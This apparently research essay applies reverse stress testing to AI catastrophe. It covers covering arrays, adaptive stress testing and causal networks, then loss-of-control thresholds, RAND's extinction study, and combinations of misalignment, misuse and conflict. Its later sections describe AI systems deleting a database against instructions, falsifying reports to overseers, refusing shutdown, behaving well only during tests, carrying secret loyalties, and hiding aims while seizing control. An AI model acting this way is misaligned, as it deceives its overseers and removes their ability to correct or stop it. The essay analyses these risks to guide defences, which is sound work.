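Any two columns contain all four pairings of yes and no. Testers call such a table a covering array. Run 4 combines rising rates with a run on deposits, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank. The array leaves out the case in which all three conditions hold, so it could miss a failure that occurs only in that case.

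Four runs instead of eight is a small saving, but the saving grows quickly as conditions are added. With 20 yes-or-no conditions, eight runs can cover every setting of every pair, and fewer than 70 can cover every setting of every triple. Twenty factors with five possible values each have about 95 trillion full combinations, but *Combinatorial Testing* reports that as few as 45 runs can cover all the pairs.

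To learn how large a combination testers should cover, NIST counted how many factors had to coincide to trigger real software failures in studies between 1999 and 2004. Most failures needed one or two factors, and failures that needed more were progressively rarer. The Engineer's *NIST updates debugging software* puts the share triggered by two factors at 70% to 95%, which probably includes failures that needed only one. An early summary, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, found a maximum of four to six factors in six studies and called the evidence "certainly not conclusive". NIST's *Our Research Program* has since extended the finding to thousands of failure reports, all or nearly all of which involved no more than six factors. Dark Reading's *NIST Offers Improved Software Testing* reports that, in several studies comparing the method with testing every combination,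 the method found the same faults with 20 to 700 times fewer tests.

This is good evidence about software but weaker evidence about anything else, because wars and banking crises need not follow the same pattern. Even for software, the reports may undercount faults that need many conditions. A fault that needs eight conditions would rarely occur, and engineers who saw it once might never work out the cause.

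Covering arrays also need care when every "yes" is a disaster. In the eight-run array for 20 conditions, about half the conditions hold in a typical run. A program can easily cope with ten settings switched on, but ten simultaneous disasters would bring down almost anything, and it would be hard to tell which pair was responsible. It is usually better to test each of the 190 pairs with everything else normal.

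Runs that combine many conditions can still be useful if adding a condition never prevents a failure. In that case, a system that survives ten conditions at once would also survive any of the 45 pairs and 120 triples among them, so one run rules out all of those combinations. If the system fails, the tester can remove one condition at a time, restoring it only if the system then survives. After at most ten more runs, the remaining conditions form a minimal cut set. This method works with any simulator and doesn't require a fault tree.

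Flood and Korenko (2015), in *Systematic Scenario Selection*, use a similar idea for continuous factors such as interest rates. They spread a small number of scenarios evenly to avoid blind spots. But their method takes its scenarios from a joint probability distribution, so it can't be used without one.

### Adaptive stress testing

In many failures, the order and timing of events matter as much as the events themselves. Whether two aircraft collide, for example, depends on what each pilot does from second to second. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applies the method of that name to this problem. The method searches a simulator for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. It uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error which choices earn the highest reward. At each step, the algorithm chooses a disturbance, such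 as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft, and the simulator works out the result.

The user supplies the simulator, a definition of failure, a measure of how close a run came to failing, and the probability of each disturbance in a given situation. The method therefore needs some probabilities, but only for small, familiar events. Nobody has to know in advance how those events combine or which combinations are fatal.

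| Point in the run | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step before the end | log p(x, given s) |
| The end, if the system has failed | a fixed bonus |
| The end, if it has not failed | −d |

Here p is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of disturbance x in situation s, and d is the distance by which the run missed failure. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that end in failure, the most likely one gets the highest total reward.

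Suppose the bonus is 100. A run that fails after two disturbances, each with a probability of one in ten, scores 100 − 4.6 = 95.4. A run that fails after a one-in-1,000 disturbance and an ordinary step with a probability of 90% scores 93.0. A run with two ordinary steps that misses failure by 20 units scores −20.2. The algorithm therefore learns to cause a failure, and to prefer two fairly unlikely events to one extreme event. Before it has found any failures, the penalty d helps it by showing which runs came close.

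Lee and colleagues used simulations to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X was then being developed to replace TCAS, the system in use. The researchers counted a run as a failure if two aircraft passed within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The US aviation regulator had provided the software in a form that hid its inner workings, so they steered the simulation by choosing the numbers that start its random number generator.

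The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 encounters among three. These are not accident rates, because the aircraft started on courses likely to bring them together and the algorithm then made the encounters more dangerous. Ordinary random simulation, given the same computing time for the two-aircraft encounters, found no near-collisions.

Few of the near-collisions had a single cause. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond to a warning, so one pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. The aircraft were also turning towards each other, which left less time to correct the mistake, and one had changed its rate of climb or descent twice before the warning.

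The three-aircraft encounters included a failure that tests with two aircraft could not have revealed. The systems on each pair of aircraft exchange messages to coordinate which will climb and which will descend. With three aircraft, one of them may receive conflicting messages, in which case it stays level and the others fly around it. In some of the encounters, all three received conflicting messages and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew about this problem, but the algorithm found it without any prior information about it.

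A variation on the method compares two systems by running them side by side and rewarding the algorithm when only one fails. In 2,700 encounters, Lee and colleagues found 28 paths on which ACAS X had a near-collision and TCAS did not, and 39 on which the reverse happened. ACAS X was safer overall, but it tended to warn pilots later. This avoided unnecessary alarms but sometimes left too little time. Anyone replacing one safeguard with another could use this kind of test to find what the change makes worse.

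The accuracy of the simulator limits the results. This one left out the early alerts that tell pilots about nearby traffic, so sudden manoeuvres looked more likely than they are. The method also treats all failures as equally bad. A search that finds nothing does not prove that the system is safe, because the algorithm may have missed a failure.

### Rebonato's causal networks

Banks have no simulator for events such as the break-up of the euro. Before 2008, their risk managers could calculate what such an event would cost but had no idea how likely it was, so they had no way to decide whether to act. EDHEC's *Stress Testing with Bayesian Nets and Related Techniques* quotes an earlier description of this situation as a "statistical purgatory". The finance researcher Riccardo Rebonato proposed a solution that relies on expert judgement.

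Rebonato and Denev (2011), in *Coherent Asset Allocation and Diversification in the Presence of Stress Events*, start with a handful of yes-or-no events that could badly hurt a portfolio. They draw an arrow from each event to those it could directly cause, and ask experts how likely each event is given its causes. This kind of diagram is called a Bayesian network. Multiplying the answers gives the probability of any combination:

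P(all the events) = product of P(each event, given its direct causes).

The approach suits the way people think. Rebonato (2015) points out in *How to Escape the Statistical Purgatory of Stress Testing* that hardly anyone could estimate their chance of being hit by a car tomorrow, or of going to hospital, but most people could reasonably guess the chance of going to hospital if a car hit them.

In an invented example, a bank fails if both its bonds lose value and its depositors withdraw their money. A jump in interest rates would reduce the value of the bonds. Either that jump or a slump in the technology sector could lead depositors to withdraw.

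| Event | Judged probability |
|---|---|
| Interest rates jump | 10% |
| Technology slumps | 20% |
| Depositors leave, if both happen | 50% |
| Depositors leave, if only one happens | 10% |
| Depositors leave, if neither happens | 1% |
| Bonds lose value, if rates jump | 90% |
| Bonds lose value, if rates do not jump | 2% |

The chance that all four events happen is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.9%. Including the other ways that depositors could leave and bonds could lose value raises the chance of failure to 1.7%. A jump in interest rates makes both withdrawals and bond losses more likely, so treating them as unrelated would understate the chance of failure as 0.5%.

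For six events there are 63 separate joint probabilities, and nobody could sensibly judge them one by one. The network replaces them with fewer, easier questions. To avoid false precision, Rebonato and Denev ask whether an event is likely to happen every few years, once in a business cycle or once in a century, and whether one event makes another a little more likely, much more likely or almost certain.

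Changing the answers shows which ones matter. If the 50% in the example were 25%, the chance of failure would drop from 1.7% to 1.2%. Doubling the 2% in the last row would hardly change it. In a realistic network, too, Rebonato found that only a few inputs had much effect, so experts can spend most of their time on those.

Missing arrows can do more harm than wrong numbers. The example has no arrow from bond losses to departing depositors, although such losses can start a run. It therefore understates the danger, and changing the numbers in the table would not reveal why. A Bayesian network, like a fault tree, cannot contain loops.

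Experts can sometimes start from existing figures. *Bringing together stress testing and capital models* (2015), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, fills in a similar network from the correlations in a standard capital formula. This makes the work easier, but the method then depends on correlations again.

### Ranking and ruling out

Some conditions are so unfamiliar that experts will not give them even a rough probability. The experts may still be able to rank scenarios by likelihood, as the FSA allowed banks to do. Part of the ranking follows from logic alone, because a scenario that includes every condition of another, plus others, cannot be more likely than it.

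Scenarios that share a condition are also easier to compare. To judge whether a war combined with a cyberattack is more likely than a war combined with a bank run, an analyst does not need to know how likely the war is, only whether a cyberattack or a bank run is more likely once the war has started.

People can also rule out combinations whose conditions contradict each other. With 20 conditions, this means judging 190 pairs. Each pair that could not occur together eliminates a quarter of the full combinations, or 262,144 of 1,048,576. A wrong judgement would exclude just as many by mistake, so whoever rules out a pair should write down why it is impossible.

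Rough probabilities also need to be checked for consistency. Suppose an expert gives a recession a 50% chance, says that a recession would bring a wave of defaults with 80% probability, and puts the overall chance of a wave of defaults at 10%. The first two answers imply that the overall chance is at least 40%. Rebonato and Denev mention standard techniques for finding the nearest consistent set of numbers, but going back to the expert first is probably better, because the contradiction may come from a misunderstanding that calculation can't fix.

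### Why detailed stories seem likely

Combined scenarios have a further problem, which is that a good story makes them seem more likely than they are. Every added detail makes a scenario less probable, or at best leaves its probability unchanged:

P(a and b) ≤ P(a).

People often judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. In July 1982, psychologists questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their typical answer was 0.14%. Others estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations, and their typical answer was 0.47%.

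A more charitable explanation of this result is that the invasion reminded the second group of a route to a diplomatic break that the first group had overlooked, in which case the first group's estimate was too low. But people make the same mistake even when they see both options. When students were asked whether a man picked at random was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, 58% chose the second. The proportion dropped to 29% when the age condition applied to a different man, which suggests that the connection between age and heart attacks misled them.

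The psychologists suspected that people judge how likely the effect would be given the cause, and that this influences their estimate of how likely the two are together. Rebonato asks experts for the same judgement, but it does no harm in his method because the calculation multiplies it by the probability of the cause. A story includes no such calculation, so it can seem more likely than it is. If a scenario has five steps and each is 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, every step sounds convincing, but the chance of all five happening is only about one in three.

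To guard against this, experts should judge the conditions before anyone writes the story that connects them. They should also think in numbers of cases where they can. In one well-known version of the problem, asking how many people out of 100 fitted each description cut the error rate from about 85% to about 20%. Minimal cut sets also help, because they contain no unnecessary details. The pair "rates jump and depositors leave" covers every story in which both happen, whoever started the rumour and whatever day it spread, so it is at least as likely as any one of those stories.

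Combinations can be likely enough to worry about even when each one is rare. People tend to underestimate outcomes that can happen in many ways. If each of 190 pairs were fatal and had a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring in a given year, and the pairs rarely overlapped, the total chance of failure would be almost 2% a year.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on what people already have.

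| What people have | Suitable method | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| An understanding of how the parts depend on one another | Fault tree | All the minimal cut sets in the tree |
| A system they can test quickly, with many possible settings | Combinatorial testing | Failures that need only a few factors |
| A simulator in which events unfold over time | Adaptive stress testing | Likely paths to failure |
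| Experts who understand causes but have few past cases | Causal network | Rough probabilities for combinations |

A bank could also combine these methods, using a fault tree to find its smallest fatal combinations and a causal network to estimate which of them are likely enough to need attention. If it later built a simulator, adaptive stress testing could show whether the order of events mattered.

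A fault tree is usually the easiest method to start with because it needs no probabilities, software or past failures. This also makes it a natural first step for AI, where most of the conditions that matter have happened rarely or never. But it works only if people agree on which failure to put at the top of the tree.

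## What would count as failure for AI

A bank's reverse stress test looks for events that could make the bank itself fail. For AI, people would have to choose what might fail and how badly. Both choices change what the search finds, because a company may be ruined with little effect on a country, or stay profitable through events that devastate the country.

### What takes the bank's place

The company that develops an AI system is the simplest candidate to run a reverse stress test. It has a board, accounts and staff who know the system, so it could run the test much as a bank does. But a bank's failure hurts its customers, whereas an AI developer could go bankrupt without harming anyone outside the company, or be profitable while its systems cause a disaster. The developer would therefore have to start from harm to other people and work back to what could cause it. It would also know little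 about conditions outside the company, such as how well hospitals could cope with a cyberattack.

A government could instead test the state's ability to respond. The state would fail if an emergency required more from its engineers, hospitals and officials than they could provide. This test also covers misuse and conflict, and a government can fix at least some of the weaknesses it finds. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes ways to measure countries' resilience to the risks of advanced AI. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adapts that framework to individual companies, and measures what a company adds to society's resilience rather than the company's own strength.

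Testing humanity as a whole would cover harm that crosses borders, which a national test could easily miss. But humanity has no board to approve the test and nobody to carry out the mitigating actions. A state, or a few allied states, is probably the most practical subject, as long as the test allows scenarios that start abroad.

### A number of deaths or dollars

The simplest breaking point is an amount of damage. California's SB 53 (2025), a law for developers of the most powerful AI models, includes one in its definition of "catastrophic risk". This is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of such a model "will materially contribute to" either of two outcomes. One is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The other is "more than one billion dollars" in "damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must come "from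 a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

- It provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

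The phrase "materially contribute" leaves room for combined scenarios, since the model need not be the only cause, but other parts of the definition exclude some of them. The law excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a search using this definition might miss a misaligned system that American forces lawfully kept running during a war. It would also miss a hundred smaller incidents that together did far more damage than one large one.

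Legislators chose this threshold and changed it during drafting. It was more than 100 people in a California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft, and more than 50 in a later Assembly analysis.

Either number is low enough for a single cause to reach. Someone who used AI to make a weapon could kill 51 people in a peaceful country whose AI systems all worked as intended. Here are some invented figures for the damage that different conditions would do to one country:

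| Conditions | Damage |
|---|---|
| Misalignment only | $2bn |
| Misuse only | $5bn |
| Conflict only | $50bn |
| Misalignment and misuse | $30bn |
| Misuse and conflict | $200bn |
| Misalignment and conflict | $400bn |
| All three | $20,000bn |

If the breaking point is $1 billion, each condition is fatal by itself, so there are no jointly fatal combinations to find. At $100 billion there are two minimal cut sets, conflict with misuse and conflict with misalignment. At $1 trillion the only minimal cut set is all three conditions together. SB 53's $1 billion threshold may suit a law that makes developers assess and report their risks, but a search for jointly fatal combinations needs a breaking point higher than the damage any one condition could do.

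### When nobody can switch it off

People could also define failure as losing the ability to correct or shut down AI systems. This can happen well before the worst damage, much as a bank can lose the market's confidence while it still has plenty of capital.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has tried to sort such failures by degree. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Only 12 were concrete enough for the researchers to estimate the economic damage. They distinguish three degrees:

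- **Deviation:** an AI system does something unwanted, but people can easily stop it. In one real case, a coding system deleted a company's database after people had told it to change nothing.
- **Bounded loss of control:** the damage is great, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control:** the harm is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

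Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded and four were Strict. The boundary between Deviation and Bounded is about $1.4 billion, which is a 2011 US government threshold for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation.

The researchers wanted to measure severity separately from persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to stop. But the scenarios contained little information about persistence, so the researchers used the same estimate of economic damage for both. In practice, their scale is mostly another damage threshold, and it cannot distinguish a huge loss that is over in a day from a smaller one that nobody can stop.

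*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts a definition of loss of control in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". People need a plan for containing the system if regaining control would be extremely costly, but if it would be impossible, a plan for afterwards is useless and they have to change the conditions beforehand. They could, for example, build robots that stop working without regular authorisation from hardware under human control, or keep physical off switches at power stations that no cyberattack can bypass.

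| Outcome | Stix and colleagues | Gruetzemacher |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent deletes a database, and staff stop it at once | Deviation | Too mild to count |
| An AI system spreads through power grids, and removing it takes months | Bounded | Extremely costly |
| People survive but can never regain control | Outside the study | Impossible |
| Everyone dies | Strict | Impossible |

The two schemes differ most on whether to count a world in which people survive but lose control. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out because it is so uncertain. Gruetzemacher includes it, which matters for a reverse test because a search that starts from extinction would not cover the events that lead to disempowerment.

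"Extremely costly" also needs care, because a high cost can stop people from acting at all. Gruetzemacher suggests that officials should take a drastic containment measure only when the damage from the AI system is roughly as large as the damage the measure would do. Shutting down power grids, for instance, could harm billions of people. Let D be the further harm if an AI system keeps running and K the harm from shutting it down. People have good reason to shut it down when

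K < D.

Suppose D is $500 billion. In peacetime, shutting the system down would cost $200 billion, so the government does it. During a military standoff, the same shutdown would disable the country's cyber defences and cost an expected $2 trillion, so the government leaves the system on. The off switch works in both cases. Defining the breaking point only as the physical inability to shut the system down would miss the second case, so the definition should also include cases where nobody could reasonably order a shutdown.

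Stix and colleagues describe an even earlier point, a "state of vulnerability", which an AI system reaches when it has, or could get, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. A search that started here would look for the decisions that gave the system its access, and people could check many of those against records of what each system is permitted to do. But a great many useful systems might qualify, and then the search would not help anyone decide which to worry about.

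### RAND's search from extinction

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a study that worked back from human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American. His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction. They asked only whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone and set aside whether it would try.

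The RAND team examined three ways AI could cause human extinction. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study's conclusion on each.

| Method | Main obstacle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Even all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would leave survivors | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Engineered diseases | Isolated communities would escape infection | Possible, but the team could not say how likely |
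| Powerful greenhouse gases | Somebody would have to make hundreds of megatons without being stopped | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

The extreme breaking point explains much of this. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would be by far the worst disaster in history, but more than 800,000 people would survive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The surprise was that the gases needed to make the whole Earth uninhabitable would weigh less than the plastic people make each year.

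By working backwards, the team also identified four things an AI system would have to do: aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, so in a fault tree they would sit under an AND gate. The aim could come from misalignment, or from misuse if a person deliberately gave it to the system.

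The study considered the three methods mainly one at a time, although the team acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine them. This could make a big difference, because the shares of people who survive each disaster multiply:

survivors = population × share surviving the first × share surviving the second.

If a disease leaves 800,000 people alive and a second disaster kills 99.5% of them, 4,000 remain. A disease alone would have to kill 99.99995% of people to leave as few. The study's own example is a disease that need not be more than 99% lethal if nuclear strikes hit the places where survivors live.

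*Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an AI system much cleverer than the researchers would not have to choose any of their three methods. The criticism is fair and applies to any search that works from a list. The list of four requirements depends less on which method the AI chooses, but people need to keep checking it against what AI can do. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported in September that experts generally did not think existing chatbots were plotting to end the world, but that some AI agents had recently acted autonomously and maliciously.

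### What could play the part of capital

A bank's capital can absorb a loss from any cause. A state's closest equivalent is spare defensive capacity, the people, equipment and supplies it has beyond its everyday needs and could use in an emergency. There is no agreed unit for measuring this capacity.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* distinguishes coping capacity, which helps a society absorb and recover from a shock, from the longer-term capacities to adapt and to change institutions more deeply. Coping capacity is the most like capital because it has to be in place when the crisis starts. It is hard to tell how much of it exists for AI emergencies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested", with plans for responding to cyberattacks among the more mature.

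A single unit may not be possible, because a country cannot restart a power grid with empty hospital beds. It might do better to track each kind of capacity separately:

share of capacity used = amount the scenario requires ÷ amount available.

The state would reach its breaking point when any essential share passed 100%. This resembles a bank's liquidity coverage ratio turned upside down.

Suppose a country has 1,000 engineers who can rebuild computer systems after an attack. Criminals use AI to attack its hospitals, and the repairs need 600 engineers. Removing a misaligned AI system from the power grid would also need 600. The country can handle either emergency alone, but both at once would take 120% of its engineers. If a war had already drawn 450 engineers into the armed forces, the remaining 550 would be too few for either emergency. Estimating the damage from each event in dollars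 would not reveal these shortages.

Some of what Gruetzemacher calls resilience would work like capital. Food stocks and spare power equipment would reduce the harm from a shutdown, whatever its cause. They would also make officials more willing to order one, because they would lower K in the earlier example. Capital has a similar side effect when it reassures a bank's depositors.

### Part of a failure, or all of it

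The ECB specified a partial loss, a fall of 300 basis points in the capital ratio, which most banks would survive. An equivalent for AI might be that for three days nobody can shut down a widely used AI system, or that a crisis occupies all of a country's computer engineers for a month.

Defining failure as a partial loss has several advantages. People can compare the scenarios with real blackouts, pandemics and cyberattacks, and they are less likely to dismiss the exercise as science fiction. If several countries use the same target, they can compare how much would have to go wrong in each. Countries could also use scenarios they narrowly survive to test their emergency plans, as banks use near-default scenarios to test their recovery plans.

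Partial and total failures may have different causes, as moderate and severe losses did for some of the Swiss franc loans that Breuer and colleagues studied. Careless AI agents might cause most three-day emergencies, while a permanent loss of control might require a system that had hidden its aims for years. Someone who studied only the three-day emergencies could spend the whole budget on careless agents and do nothing to prevent a permanent loss of control.

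It therefore makes sense to run both searches. The partial one can improve response plans, while the total one can show what people have to prevent, because they will have no chance to respond.

### Failures that build up slowly

Each breaking point so far happens at a particular time. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI could also cause a catastrophe gradually. In what she calls the decisive version, a very powerful AI system causes a sudden disaster. In the accumulative version, many smaller harms weaken society over the years until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

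Her example is set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate almost impossible, automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few people trust their governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe official information begin to riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

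Kasirzadeh's theory requires only a modest trigger, but her example is simultaneous blackouts on three continents, which would be a disaster in any year. The example shows how earlier damage could make recovery harder, but it is less convincing evidence that a small event would be enough. She also considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and answers that today's world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but the world recovered from it.

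Even so, slow erosion is a serious problem for a reverse test. Suppose a country can withstand a shock of size 100, and its capacity shrinks by 5% a year. After t years it can withstand

100 × 0.95ᵗ.

A shock of size 60 does not break the country at first, but it does after ten years, when the country's capacity has fallen to 59.9. A tester who looks only for sudden events would attribute the failure to the shock and might recommend better protection against it. To find the erosion, the tester has to treat the country's starting condition as a risk factor and let it vary.

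Failure may have no trigger. Gruetzemacher uses the term "slow capture" for a society that comes to depend on AI in one sector after another while people lose the skills to manage without it. Stix and colleagues similarly argue that it may be hard to say when control was lost. In such cases, the breaking point would have to be a condition that people can check regularly. For example, a hospital could switch off its AI systems for a day each year and see whether its staff can still treat patients safely.

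Kasirzadeh does not say how much erosion is too much. She suggests that separate bodies watch different parts of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they track risks to the whole system. These bodies would first need to agree on thresholds. Bank supervisors had a long record of losses to help them set theirs.

### Does the breaking point decide the answer?

A sceptic could fairly object that the choice of breaking point determines the result. The dispute over RAND's study is an example. The Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI system could take control without killing many people, and then take as long as it needed to cause extinction. It points out that the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or roughly 0.01%. The comparison is loose, because a foreign army had already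 invaded, but conquerors usually win long before killing everyone. RAND found extinction very hard to bring about, but its researchers might have reached a much more worrying conclusion if they had taken loss of control as the breaking point.

The complaint goes too far if it means that no one can learn anything from the search. RAND's team started sceptical, chose the most demanding breaking point, and still found a possible counterexample to its own hypothesis in the greenhouse gases.

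People can also choose several breaking points before the search begins and publish the results for all of them. In the invented country with damage figures, conflict is in every minimal cut set at both $100 billion and $1 trillion, so people who disagree about which figure counts as a catastrophe could still agree to work on preventing conflict.

Agreement is harder when people have different kinds of breaking point in mind. Some would call a comfortable world without human control a catastrophe and others would not, and searching for scenarios cannot resolve that disagreement. But loss of control, including cases where a shutdown would be too damaging to order, looks like the best starting point for finding combinations, because several risks can contribute to it. Misalignment can give an AI system a reason to resist shutdown, misuse can keep the engineers busy elsewhere, and conflict can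 make a government afraid to switch the system off.

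## Finding the fatal combinations of misalignment, misuse and conflict

Suppose a government takes loss of control as its breaking point, and counts an AI system as out of control if nobody dares to switch it off. The government then has to work back to the causes. "Misalignment" is too vague to be one of them, because an inspector could not check for it by visiting a data centre, and "misuse" and "conflict" are hardly better. The government has to look for narrower conditions that somebody could check.

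### Breaking the routes into conditions

Safety engineers often look for such conditions with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They draw a system as a loop, in which a controller acts on a process through an actuator and receives feedback through a sensor. Then they look for ways each part could let the process leave its safe limits. STPA is based on STAMP, a broader theory that treats accidents as losses of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

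Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, applied the method to systems that contain AI and have human controllers. Their main table runs from effect to cause, much like a reverse stress test. An order can go wrong in four ways: people may fail to give it, give it when they shouldn't, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for the wrong length of time. The researchers then trace these mistakes back to features of AI.

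Some causes lie with the people. They may depend on an AI system so heavily that they won't take it offline even when they see they should. They may relax a safety rule after a quiet period that was due more to luck than to safety, or they may react too slowly. They can also misunderstand the system, for instance because it recognised its safety tests and behaved well only during them. Other causes lie in the equipment that connects people to the system. An AI system could send its overseers false information, or refuse a shutdown order by treating the person who gave it as an impostor.

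In their worked case, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' messages and flag bomb plots. The loss to prevent is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a plot that nobody has identified. Supervisors read samples of flagged and unflagged messages and compare the agent's work with plots they hear about from other sources. These checks can fail even if the agent isn't scheming. A supervisor might miscalculate the agent's error rate, or rely on the agent so much that its mistakes no longer lead to changes.

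Barrett and colleagues left out malicious people, interactions with other AI systems, and the managers and regulators above the operators. Those limits are reasonable for a first study, but they exclude most misuse and conflict, so the conditions for those two routes have to come from other sources.

AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize power over a country, are a useful case to study. Coup plotters normally need soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the government running, and enough refusals can stop a coup. AI systems that obey only the plotters would remove that obstacle. The head of an AI company could also train a secret loyalty into systems that an army later buys, or reserve the most capable system for a few people. One thing to check, therefore, is whether one person can change a military AI system without anyone else's approval.

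A secret loyalty also shows that the three routes overlap. The system looks misaligned to the army, because it has aims that its users never intended, but it is also a tool for misuse that does what the person who planted the loyalty wanted. The analyst doesn't need to choose between these labels, because "The army's AI systems obey somebody outside the chain of command" can go into a fault tree as a single event, whoever or whatever caused it.

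| Route | Condition | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | An AI system gives its overseers false reports | Compare its reports with records it cannot alter |
| Misalignment | It can do more than its overseers think | Look for abilities that earlier tests missed |
| Misalignment | It acts faster than people can respond | Measure the time from a harmful action to the first human response |
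| Misuse | Attackers can use AI to break into well-defended networks | Test the strongest models they could steal, rent or trick |
| Misuse | One person can secretly change a military AI system | Try to make a harmless change without approval |
| Misuse | Attackers can damage services faster than engineers repair them | Time a repair drill |
| Conflict | Rival states stop answering each other's warnings | Test the hotline every week |
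| Conflict | Allies keep their engineers and spare parts for themselves | Record which requests for help they refuse |
| Any of the three | Nobody can afford to switch an AI system off | Run the service without it for a day |
| Any of the three | Officials have suspended a safety rule | Keep a dated list of exceptions |

Some of these conditions need a threshold, and developers have already written a few. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. An analyst could use that rating directly as a condition in a fault tree.

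The last two rows matter because a control system can decay for years without an accident. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, describe how weaknesses accumulate until some event exploits several of them at once. Regular audits can find these weaknesses while each still looks harmless.

### How one route worsens another

A pair of conditions can be worse than its parts for three reasons. One condition may make the other likelier, increase the damage it does, or disable a defence that would have contained it. The expected damage from conditions a and b happening together is

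P(a) × P(b, given a) × L(a and b).

The first kind of interaction raises the middle term, and the second raises the last. A disabled defence also raises the last term, but it needs a separate heading because the remedy is different. People can protect the defence, or build a second one, without preventing either condition.

| Pair | One makes the other likelier | One increases the other's damage | One disables a shared defence |
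|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment and misuse | Attackers tamper with an AI system's training | Intruders enter a network whose AI manager is already ignoring its staff | The same few engineers must deal with both |
| Misalignment and conflict | Governments deploy systems before testing them properly | The faulty system controls weapons | Neither side will switch its systems off first |
| Misuse and conflict | A state shelters criminals who attack its enemy | Hackers shut down hospitals full of wounded people | Allies have no engineers to spare |

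Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, mention two of the links in the first column: misuse can corrupt training, and pressure to deploy quickly can worsen misalignment. Misuse can also lead to conflict, as when a government blames a rival state for a blackout that criminals caused.

A coup could disable the human supervision that guards against misalignment. Most people would try to stop the plotters, so the plotters could not let many people supervise their AI systems. They would have to trust the systems to seize power and then hand it over to them. If the systems had aims of their own, hardly anyone would be in a position to notice.

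Two routes to catastrophe can also offset each other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that aligning an AI system may make catastrophic misuse easier, and that almost everyone who studies these risks has overlooked this. A system that reliably does what its user wants is a better tool for a criminal than one that doesn't. The paper attributes the tradeoff to social conditions that people can change, and finds no clear reason to think that a measure that is very good at reducing one of the risks will increase the other. Where the tradeoff exists, a standard fault tree will mislead, because it assumes that an extra failure never makes catastrophe less likely.

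Published scenarios sometimes combine misalignment, misuse and conflict. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an AI race that raises international tension, after which an authoritarian regime uses AI to hack an autonomous weapons system. The race is a form of conflict, the hacking is misuse, and the weapons may then stop doing what their owners want. But the paper mentions this example only in passing and otherwise analyses its risks one at a time.

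The conflict need not be between great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines whether smaller conflicts could make a great-power war more likely, or increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism or from losing control of AI. It studies each path separately and acknowledges that this can cause two errors. Adding the separate results will give too low a total where the paths reinforce one another, but may count the same risk more than once where they share a cause, such as the spread of powerful AI to more countries. Because one error lowers the total and the other raises it, the separate results don't show whether the total is too high or too low. Drawing the shared cause once in a diagram, with arrows to everything it affects, avoids the double counting.

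### What happened in 2026

Events in 2026 provide evidence for several of these conditions, but only separately. None of them shows two routes combining.

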